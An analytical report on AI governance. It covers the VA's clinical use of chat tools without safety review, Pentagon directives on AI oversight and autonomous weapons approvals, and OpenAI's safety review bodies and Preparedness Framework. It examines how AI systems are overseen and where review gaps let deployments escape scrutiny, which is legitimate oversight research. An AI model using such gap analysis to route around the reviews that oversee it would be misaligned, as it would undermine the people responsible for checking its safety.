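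The weakness seems to lie in the authority the directive grants. The clause the inspectors quote covers safety *programmes*, such as the system for reporting medical errors. A chat tool is not a safety programme, and the clause does not require anyone to tell the centre before giving doctors a new tool. The centre could carry out its duties under the clause and still learn of the tools after everyone else. The clause could also be read more broadly, so that oversight of patient safety programmes covers anything that may hurt a patient, in which case the institute ignored the directive. The inspectors do not accuse anyone of a breach, and the wording is probably too general to support such a charge.

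Because VHA issued the directive, it binds only VHA's own units, including the National AI Institute. The chief AI officer's team was in another part of the department, so even a clause requiring consultation before launch would have bound only one of the two partners, unless the Secretary or someone else with authority over both had signed a matching order.

No later directive had filled this gap by September 2025, when every employee had access to a chat tool. VHA's list shows no directive issued between September 2019 and September 2025 with AI in its title. The Digital Health Office had written guidance on the appropriate clinical use of VA GPT, but the inspectors cite it as a draft. In July 2023 the institute and the Office of Information and Technology had also issued a joint bulletin warning that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety. The people who ran the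 tools therefore knew of the danger in general terms, but had no rule on whom to involve.

The centre tried to get involved. Its lead on AI told the inspectors that patient safety staff should take part "even for awareness", but reported only one meeting with the Digital Health Office about AI and said that other approaches had not led to a joint working group. If the centre had held a decision right, it could have withheld its approval until a second meeting took place. The inspectors describe no escalation route that the centre could have used instead.

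The problem also predates the chat tools. In an earlier review of VHA's patient safety programme, patient safety officers and managers told VA OIG that decision makers did not always consider patient safety. Most of the officers also had duties outside the safety programme, and many managers reported burnout. That review took place under a 2011 handbook. Directive 1050.01 replaced the handbook in 2023, but VA OIG notes that its language on the safety programme is similar. Moving that language into a directive gave it more force, but it still attached no right to any particular decision.

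The January memorandum contained no recommendations, but VA's AI leaders responded by giving the centre a seat on the AI Assessment Subcommittee and planning a shared definition of an AI patient safety error. The centre's own approaches had not achieved this, so the audit became an expensive substitute for the missing escalation route.

### The scribe and the chat tools

VHA had another AI tool that wrote medical notes, and that tool went through a proper review. Ambient AI Scribe, which VHA is piloting, listens to a visit and drafts the note. VA classed it as rights-impacting and safety-impacting in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025. It did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, and almost every difference in treatment followed from that label:

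| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Testing and an impact assessment | No such requirement |
| Training | Training and assessment of operators | General training, tip sheets and presentations |
| During use | Monitoring for poor performance and harm | No central check of prompts or output |
| Feedback | VA must consult users and the public | Voluntary discussion sites |
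| Failure to comply | VA must stop the use | No equivalent rule |

Suppose one doctor takes part in the scribe pilot and a colleague does not. The colleague pastes the transcript of a visit into VA GPT, adds a prompt that another employee has shared, and copies the result into the record. Both patients now have a note drafted by AI. VA tested the scribe for this task and monitors how well it performs, but it relies on the colleague to notice mistakes in the note from VA GPT.

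VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of the individual user. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools combine and transform their sources into new text. After the January memorandum, a VA official also argued to Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and make every decision about care themselves. That argument comes closer to OMB's "principal basis" test, but clinicians make the decisions when they use the scribe too, so it would exempt both the scribe and the chat tools or neither. WMAR-2 News asked the department's Maryland health system whether clinicians must verify AI text before it enters a record, and did not get an answer (*As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*).

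VA's inventory of AI uses may explain why its chat tools were not labelled high-impact. MeriTalk's *VA Reports 367 AI Use Cases in 2025 as Deployments Expand* notes that VA presented VA GPT there as a chat interface for administrative tasks, with over 95,000 users. That description is accurate but leaves out clinical notes. OMB treats patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment as high-impact uses. The inventory has a category for uses that VA presumed to be high-impact and then exempted, but it was empty, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. So VA seems never to have formally decided that drafting notes with a chat tool was low-risk. It apparently classed the tool by its intended purpose, and nobody had to consider how doctors used it.

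The results look odd beside the rest of the inventory. According to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026), VA classes the public chatbot on its website as high-impact, although it mainly helps veterans find information and complete tasks. A press secretary told the paper that VA continuously monitors its high-impact uses and discontinues any it cannot bring into compliance. That promise covered the website's chatbot but not the tools that clinicians used with patient records.

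A general-purpose tool is awkward to classify. If VA had labelled all of VA GPT high-impact, rules meant for medical decisions would have applied to an employee tidying up meeting minutes. But OMB's category applies to uses, and one tool can have several, so VA could have listed "drafting clinical notes with VA GPT" as a separate use and applied the scribe's safeguards only to that.

*VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) describes how VA OIG's own inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses for the office's reports on hospitals. VA OIG declared that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for its findings, much the same exemption that VA relied on. But the inspectors used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, whereas VA had not centrally reviewed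 or evaluated its clinicians' prompts. The inspectors also checked the output against the source material and described the procedure in the report.

### What the counts can show

Two VHA employees had built a prompt-sharing application, which the chief AI officer's team hosted on its Microsoft Teams site. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and classed 79 (59%) as clinical. Of the clinical prompts, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising patient care and 6 for other purposes.

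VA has no means of measuring how much of the tools' use is clinical. The 59% is not an estimate of it, because people chose to upload these prompts, and those who write elaborate prompts for medical notes may be keener to share them than those who ask for help with an email. The inspectors counted 10,997 active users over 90 days on the chief AI officer's site and 4,835 on the institute's, but a person can read a discussion site without using the tools for patient care. The prompts show that staff were writing and sharing clinical instructions on a site that belonged to the official responsible for AI risk, so his team could have learned of the clinical use by reading it.

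The inspectors cited a published study of AI-written clinical text to indicate the likely error rate. In that study, 1.5% of the output was invented, and the researchers considered 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of these omissions were serious. Serious inventions therefore made up about 0.7% of the output, and serious omissions about 0.6% of the relevant sentences. These rates come from a different system and different prompts, so they do not carry over to VA GPT. The inspectors' stronger point is that the prompt affects the error rate, and VA did not test its employees' prompts.

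VHA records medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This result offers little reassurance, because the system had no category for AI and could hardly have produced any other. The patient safety manager who files a report may choose a category that fits what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, and never mention that a chat tool had drafted the note. VA also does not label records that AI helped to write, so an investigator who suspects a chat tool was involved cannot go back and check.

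Finding no reports rules out little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Let *p* be the chance that an incident involving a chat tool leads to a report that mentions AI. If there were *N* such incidents, the chance that a search finds nothing is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were 10% and there were 30 incidents, a search would find nothing only about 4% of the time, so an empty result would be fairly good evidence of fewer than 30 incidents. If *p* were 1%, a search would miss all 30 incidents 74% of the time, and an empty result would become unlikely only at around 300 incidents. Nobody knows *p*, but what the inspectors found about the reporting system suggests that it is low.

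The search also covered AI other than chat tools. According to MeriTalk, VA had 107 health and medical uses of AI deployed or in pilots, including devices that assist with colonoscopies. It is hard to believe that none of them contributed to an error or near miss, so the count of zero is better evidence of incomplete reporting than of safe tools.

The patient safety centre had anticipated this problem. In 2025 it asked for AI to be added to the system's drop-down list of causes, but the request produced no formal decision. The centre had oversight of the safety programmes that depend on the system, but it could not change the list on its own because VHA shares the system with the Pentagon's Defense Health Agency. Cheryl Mason, the Inspector General, told WMAR-2 News that each medical professional was left more or less alone to decide how and where to report a problem with AI.

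### The leaders' reasons

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One leader cited official guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level" and to keep bureaucratic oversight to a minimum.

OMB's memorandum partly supports VA's leaders. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation" and to have officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. But the second instruction applies to a trained official who signs an impact assessment after an independent reviewer has commented on it. A nurse who pastes a patient's history into Copilot Chat has no assessment to sign and no reviewer's comments. VA's leaders passed the risk to the user without the documents OMB requires when an official accepts risk. As the inspectors pointed out, the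 memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

The dates also weaken the explanation. OMB issued its instruction in April 2025, while WMAR-2 News reports that parts of VA's health system had used AI since 2023. The pressure to cut oversight may well explain why the tools reached every employee so quickly in 2025, but not why nobody had brought in the patient safety centre during the previous two years. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* puts the administration's policy near the centre of its account. The inspectors wrote more cautiously that the emphasis on reducing barriers "influenced oversight decisions".

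### The recommendations and the reply

The inspectors addressed three recommendations to John Bartrum, then Under Secretary for Health. He replied on 19 May 2026 and set April 2027 as the target date for all three.

| Recommendation | Reply | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Review the use of chat tools, define permitted clinical uses, oversight responsibilities and risk mitigation, and plan how to put these into effect | Concurs in principle | AI in Healthcare Workgroup, with the AI Assessment Subcommittee and regional AI leaders |
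| Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as the scribe to the chat tools | Concurs | AI in Healthcare Workgroup |
| Build AI risks into the patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Concurs | National AI Institute and National Center for Patient Safety |

Bartrum did not explain why he agreed to the first recommendation only "in principle". His action plan covers much of what the inspectors asked for, including staff responsibilities, testing before deployment, monitoring and penalties for misuse. But the inspectors recommended that the Under Secretary define permitted uses and oversight responsibilities, and the plan instead has a workgroup "develop guidance" on them. Penalties are hard to enforce through guidance, because a manager who disciplines a doctor for misusing a chat tool will need a binding rule. The plan does not mention a directive.

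The inspectors' second recommendation asked only for an evaluation, but the reply promises the chat tools most of the scribe's safeguards. It does not promise to class the tools' clinical use as high-impact. Without that label, OMB's order to stop a non-compliant use and its rules on recording waivers do not apply. VHA would be applying the safeguards by choice and could relax them without telling OMB.

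The new structure formalises the partnership between the National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's office, which had run the tools together informally. They now co-chair the workgroup that will write the rules for the tools, while the patient safety centre sits on the separate AI Assessment Subcommittee. Progress on the first recommendation goes to the Under Secretary through the workgroup and the IT Committee, and the centre reports on the third through the subcommittee. The plan does not make clear whether an objection from the centre would delay a draft rule or only be recorded in the minutes. A clause in both charters could settle this, for instance by requiring the centre's written agreement before any chat tool enters clinical use and sending disputes to the Under Secretary.

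Responsibility for the work on reporting is clearer. The centre is leading it and plans to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system. It also wants investigators to recognise when AI has contributed to an error, and will run a campaign encouraging staff to report such cases. That should increase the number of reports mentioning AI, and an early rise would be a sign that the system has started to work. Tracing which records AI helped to write will remain difficult, because the plan promises "transparency mechanisms" without committing VA to label AI-drafted notes.

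The two officials who mattered most have since left. Worthington left in March 2026, before the final report, and his successor had no document setting out the informal partnership. Bartrum resigned in July, less than two months after signing the action plan, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*, and VA said that it would name interim leaders for VHA. His commitments belong to the office, so they pass to whoever holds it. VHA is also reorganising its management. Until somebody signs the guidance, the workgroup writing it depends on the IT Committee's continued support.

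## The Pentagon: two directives compared

VA's patient safety directive was too general to stop officials from launching chat tools without involving the centre it put in charge. The Department of Defense (DoD) has a directive with a similar weakness, the charter of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who is the senior official for AI policy. DoD Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can choose and attack targets without an operator, is much more exact.

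Kathleen Hicks approved both directives as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command. Both bind the whole department, including the military services and the combatant commands that run operations. Neither outranks the other, so any difference in how well they work must come from their wording and how officials have treated them.

### The charter's long delay

In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks ordered four organisations to merge under a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO): the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and an analytics office called Advana. The new office began work on 1 February 2022. On the same day Hicks ordered it to produce a chartering directive by 1 June 2022, together with the Office of the Director of Administration and Management, which helps to publish the department's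 policies. The Department of Defense's companion *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* required the officer to settle the boundaries of the role with other senior officials by the same date and write them into the charter.

The department missed that deadline by more than two years. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (DODIG-2025-039, 2024) found the charter still in draft in June 2024, about 28 months after the order. The instruction on how units should carry out the charter was also a draft. Officials blamed the coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the office buys and develops AI, but dropped this to concentrate on the missing documents.

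In the meantime, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*, also from February 2022, let the officer use the Secretary's authority within the assigned area, except where a statute or executive order reserved it. But the limits of that area were not agreed. The memorandum made the officer responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", while the Chief Information Officer (CIO) was already responsible for all information systems. The two offices told the evaluators that they disagreed about what "infrastructure" covers, particularly for cloud systems that include AI. Each worried that the other's duties overlapped with its own.

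The role clarity memorandum should have prevented this. According to GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer*, the memorandum kept the CIO in the lead on core infrastructure and had the CDAO help set requirements. The article also stated that the CIO would now report to the CDAO, which does not fit the list of four merged organisations. If a specialist outlet could misread the arrangement when it was released, officials elsewhere in the department may well have misread it too.

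Old documents added to the confusion. The evaluators found more than 60 laws, directives and other documents that still assigned duties to the four merged organisations, and the draft charter and instruction would have absorbed or cancelled only six of them. An official checking who was responsible for a rule on AI could still find the name of an organisation that had been merged two years earlier.

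### Two recommendations and the replies

The Inspector General recommended that the CDAO complete and publish a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. The second recommendation was to review the older documents with the Director of Administration and Management, then approve the charter and the instruction.

The CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy neither agreed nor disagreed with either. He argued that implementation guidance already existed and that the office had emailed it to data leaders across the department. The guidance did not need a formal signature, he wrote, because the strategy had one. The evaluators had classed the plan as a draft, so the two sides disagreed about whether it was in force. His letter dates the email to March 2023, eight months before the strategy came out, but the correct date is probably March 2024. He was right that a signed strategy can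 leave the details to a lower office, but an unsigned email makes it hard for anyone else to tell a final text from a draft.

He also asked the evaluators to attribute uneven use of AI to the department's "organizationally siloed structure". They declined because they had no evidence for that explanation. They closed the recommendation on the plan once the office sent them a final version. They left open the recommendation on the charter and the instruction, and would close it only after checking that the department had published both.

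### What the charter settled

The Department of Defense's charter, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect as Directive 5105.89 on 18 November 2024, four days after the date on the Inspector General's report. An official from the Inspector General's office told Federal News Network that the evaluation had helped speed up the charter. The timing makes that plausible, though the draft was already circulating.

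Under the charter, the officer reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, leads policy on AI assurance and chairs a council that oversees data governance and resolves issues over the use of AI. The officer may issue instructions that assign duties to other parts of the department, but these must go through the department's full coordination process. Duties for a military service must go through the head of that service.

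The charter deals sensibly with the argument over infrastructure. The officer now creates "digital services", defined as code, software and technical guidance, and helps units to use infrastructure. The officer *informs* the CIO on the security measures needed to authorise an AI system and on the certification of IT budgets, but the CIO still makes both decisions.

The charter gives the officer less authority over the safety of a particular system. It does not expressly let the officer refuse, pause or withdraw an AI system that a service is building. An ambitious officer might claim that the charter's general delegation of the Secretary's authority includes such a right, but a service secretary would surely dispute that. The officer is therefore closer to an adviser on individual systems, but has strong powers over the policy that everyone else must follow.

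The charter cancelled five earlier documents, including the role clarity memorandum. It also names the officer as the department's chief AI officer under President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked two months later. The clause also mentions "other applicable Presidential policies", so the officer keeps the title, but readers have to infer this.

### How quickly the charter aged

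The instruction was still in draft when the charter came out. Federal News Network reported that another agency, Washington Headquarters Services, was reviewing the draft and that the Inspector General's office expected the instruction shortly. The department does not appear to have published it since. Management had promised to define key AI terms in the instruction, and no one had yet cancelled or reassigned most of the old documents.

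On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The move took effect immediately, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025). A defence official told DefenseScoop that it would add no "additional review layers" and that the officer would keep all statutory duties.

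The department took almost three years to put the officer's direct reporting line to the Secretary in writing, and it lasted less than nine months. Feinberg had the authority to change the charter because he held the same post as the official who had approved it. But anyone who reads only the 2024 text will be wrong about who supervises the officer.

The division of responsibilities between the CDAO and the CIO has also kept changing. In September 2026 the CIO, not the CDAO, issued rules for software that developers write with AI. The rules require human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That month Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to work with the CIO and other offices on a single approval process for connecting counter-drone systems to the department's networks.

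GAO looked at the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four told GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but not knowing who will monitor a weapon is a poor sign at almost any stage. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the department.

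GAO's review director pointed out that the tenets come from a 2021 memo, not a department instruction. The division that teaches them had approval for ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staffing and clarify the duties and meeting schedule of the body that oversees AI policy, and the Pentagon agreed. Two years earlier, the Inspector General had also found that responsibilities for AI were unclear.

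### Two approvals for a weapon

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. It defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which may include a group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon set to attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target and left the weapon to find the individual tanks.

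An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and three again before fielding, unless an exemption applies:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
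| When the stage begins | For major programmes, at the formal milestone that opens development; for others, after the preliminary design review | When the weapon becomes available for operational use, whatever the purchasing route; tests, exercises and experiments do not count |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
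| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Each approver has a stated decision right. In the directive's flow chart, a refusal leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The heads of the services, the Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit the requests to a named office under the Under Secretary for Policy.

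The approvals overlap deliberately, because any of the three approvers can block a weapon. But all three must verify the same seven points at each stage, including the legal review and the test evidence. So the Vice Chairman could reasonably assume that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has studied the tests closely, while the Under Secretary assumes that the military has looked at realistic use. The directive would be stronger if it assigned each point to one approver and let the other two question the result.

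The directive also leaves a gap after fielding. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment take it outside the earlier approval, and the services must arrange monitoring. But the directive does not explicitly give any official the right to withdraw approval when an unchanged weapon performs badly in use. Commanders can presumably stop using it, and the Secretary can order them to.

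### Weapons that need no senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
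- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These weapons still need testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying arms. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms, among other things.

In a hypothetical case, the Navy puts a gun on a crewed ship to shoot down swarms of attacking drones. The gun picks its own targets and a sailor can stop it, so it is exempt from senior review as defence of a crewed vessel. The Navy then mounts the same gun on an uncrewed boat, where it is exempt as defence of that boat. Later, a commander wants the boat to patrol a strait and destroy any drone of a certain type. That is no longer defence of the boat, so the senior review applies, and the directive makes the commander responsible for not using the gun this way without approval. Cases between these two uses are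 harder to judge, because the directive does not state how far from the boat the gun may fire before defence becomes a patrol.

The directive does not identify who decides that a weapon is exempt. It makes the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment responsible for ensuring that purchasing guidance requires a written determination, which "should" be made before development and again before fielding. The programme that wants the weapon would probably write the determination. That would give the first decision to the people with the most to lose from a review, much as the tax service let project owners classify their own AI.

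The exemptions also depend on intended use. A missile whose software could choose its own targets counts as semi-autonomous if the department intends operators to choose them. This rule is practical because almost any modern guided weapon could do more with different software. However, a software update or a new tactic can therefore bring a weapon under the review without a visible change to the hardware.

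The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Only the Vice Chairman and the three Under Secretaries involved in the approvals may ask for a waiver, so a service has to persuade one of them to ask. The waiver covers the senior approvals, but the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply. The clause sets no time limit and does not require a written reason or a report, whereas OMB requires a written reason and a report when a civilian agency waives a safeguard.

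### What the working group may do

The directive set up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the approvers. Its members come from the offices of the three Under Secretaries, the General Counsel, the CDAO, the department's test director and the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints the chair and approves the group's charter.

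The group is an advisory body. It helps the approvers consider all the department's interests during a review and, if a service or agency asks, advises whether a weapon needs senior approval and what problems a review might raise. It has no stated power to open a case itself, so a programme office that is confident of its exemption can proceed without ever hearing the group's opinion. A rule that sends every written exemption to the group, with a few weeks to object, would close much of this gap without adding another approver.

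Feinberg's 2025 reorganisation also weakened one of the weapons directive's checks in this group, without changing the directive. The 2023 text gives the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering separate seats, and makes the CDAO the Secretary's adviser on AI in weapons. The two seats remain, but the CDAO now answers to that Under Secretary, who is also one of the three officials who approve a weapon before development. A CDAO representative who doubts a weapon may therefore have to contradict the Under Secretary's approval.

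### Whether the 2023 text still applies

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force, although a replacement is due. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced the Biden administration's version and ordered the department to update its policy. The department had 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish reprint of a Bloomberg story. That period ended in early September, but no revised directive seems to have come out by early December.

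The revision is likely to cover the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap but favours an update over a rewrite. A small change to the definition could move many weapons in or out of the senior review without changing the list of approvers.

New bodies have also appeared since 2023. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project's manager for unmanned systems will be the department's central organisation for autonomous systems and will test a faster way to buy them. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous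 Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had issued deadlines for the next steps.

The 2023 directive gives this manager no approval right and no seat on the working group. Its definition of fielding covers every purchasing route, so a faster route does not avoid the senior review. As with the CDAO and the CIO, the risk is that a new office with a broad title and an older office with a written right may each believe the decision is theirs.

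Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems requires every approval hurdle to have a responsible owner, a deadline and an escalation route, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days. Owners and escalation routes are good practice, and Directive 3000.09 would benefit from both. But ExecutiveGov reports no matching duty to explain an approval, which makes it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

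Congress may act as well. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on a Senate committee's approval of rules for AI and autonomous weapons in July. According to National Law Review, the committee's defence bill would also create a separate command for robotic systems with its own authority over operational testing. Neither change was law when those reports appeared. A statute would also bind the Secretary, who can currently change either directive without approval from outside the executive branch.

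### The two directives side by side

| | Charter of the CDAO (Directive 5105.89) | Autonomy in weapons (Directive 3000.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Named approvers | None for individual AI systems; the officer approves policy | Three officials by title at each stage |
| When approval is required | No set moment | Before formal development and again before fielding |
| Exemptions | No list, because there is no approval to be exempt from | Four kinds of weapon, plus systems already approved; a waiver for urgent need |
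| What an outsider can verify | The text, the delay, the change of reporting line, and two audits of responsibilities | The text; no public list of reviews, exemptions or waivers |

The charter names no approvers partly because its purpose is to create an office, whereas the weapons directive controls a decision. The department could still have given the office a decision of its own, for example by requiring the CDAO's consent before a service deployed certain kinds of AI. Such a clause would have fitted easily into a charter that already has 41 lettered duties.

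The weapons directive is more useful than the charter to an official deciding what to do. It sets out who signs, when, and what evidence they need to see. An auditor could test it by checking a list of autonomous weapons against a file of signatures. The charter is harder to test, because an officer can "lead", "advise" and "coordinate" for years without leaving a record of what changed as a result.

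The ranking of the two directives reverses on outside verification. The Inspector General could measure how late the charter was because Hicks had set a date for it, and the public could read the result. The weapons review has produced no comparable public evidence.

### Whether anyone can see the review working

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have undergone the senior review under the 2012 version. Human Rights Watch also asked which person or agency decides when a review is necessary, which the 2023 text still does not specify.

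At a briefing for campaign groups on 30 January 2023, a department official replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". That is a fair reason to withhold a weapon's name or design, but it doesn't explain why the department could not give a total.

The absence of known reviews could mean that the department built no weapon that needed one, that its programmes classed every candidate as exempt, or that it carried out reviews in secret. The 2019 finding concerns the earlier directive, so it cannot settle which of these is true now. Outsiders have no better way to tell, because a properly run review and an avoided one look the same to them.

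The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which studied the text with Human Rights Watch, also objected that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. The argument has some force, because programme managers can see from an approval procedure that the department is willing to field autonomous weapons and what conditions the weapons have to meet. The same procedure would stop a badly designed weapon if the approvers use it, though critics who want a ban will see little value in that.

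The department presented the 2023 revision as modest. Its own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said that the core remained unchanged and that new technology, reorganisation and the security environment had made an update necessary. The department has been less open about related targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026 without publishing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the English version of the Bloomberg story, the doctrine envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

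A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is accurate, few weapons that use AI would have needed the senior review so far, which would fit the lack of known cases. But the official gave no figures, and the new doctrine anticipates a change in this practice.

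The department could answer much of the criticism without revealing any weapon. Each year it could publish how many systems the three approvers reviewed, how many they refused, how many programmes claimed each exemption and how many waivers the Deputy Secretary granted. Congress could ask the Inspector General to check the totals against the classified files.

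## OpenAI: the advisory group, the executives and the board committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out who decides whether a model is safe mostly in documents that its own executives can amend. A company has no equivalent of a departmental directive. Accountability was even harder to establish for one of OpenAI's early review bodies, because the company shared it with Microsoft, then its largest investor.

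### The board shared with Microsoft

The joint Deployment Safety Board had the task of reviewing major new models for risk before either company released them. The public learned of it mainly through disputes over whether it had approved uses of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had approved them only afterwards. Because the approval came after the trials, it doesn't show whether an objection from the board would have stopped them.

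Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's directors had struggled to find out what the joint board had approved. In late 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them that the joint board had cleared three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documentation and found approval for only one. By Hagey's account, the directors learned of the India test from an employee who approached one of them after a long meeting where nobody had mentioned it. In 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department thought a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review. When she checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

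OpenAI has answered such accounts mostly in general terms. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety were not behind Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. That finding is about the directors' motives and does not settle what the joint board had approved.

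A register of releases would have settled most of this. For each release, it would need to list the model or feature, the country, the date, the people who approved it for each company and any conditions. Toner's request for documents was in effect an audit of such a register. An entry for India would have helped only if the rules made clear that a small trial counts as a release. Settling the GPT-4 Turbo disagreement would have required a separate written rule on who decides whether a model needs review at all.

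### Who decides under the 2025 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its frontier safety framework, now in its second version. It does not mention Microsoft or the joint board. It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches *High* needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development.

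| Who | How they get the post | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Leadership appoints members for one-year terms and chooses the chair | Reviews the evidence on each covered release and recommends |
| OpenAI Leadership | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Makes "all final decisions", including whether to release and which remaining risks to accept |
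| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the board of directors | Reviews decisions and requires reports from leadership |
| Board of directors | – | Reverses a decision or orders a different course "where necessary" |

"Leadership" here means one person, so each release has a single accountable person. But OpenAI sets no limit on whom the chief executive may designate, so that person could be an executive whose targets depend on the release.

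The SAG's role in releases is advisory. Leadership can decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Its members are OpenAI leaders appointed by the person they advise. The chair decides when the group cannot agree, and the framework does not provide for recording a member's dissent.

The group does make some decisions. It approves the *threat models*, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can call for deeper testing. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the "final determination". This would seem to answer the GPT-4 Turbo question, but the same document reserves "all final decisions" to leadership. If the chief executive thinks an update is too minor for review and the group disagrees, both can cite the framework. One sentence in the framework could remove this overlap.

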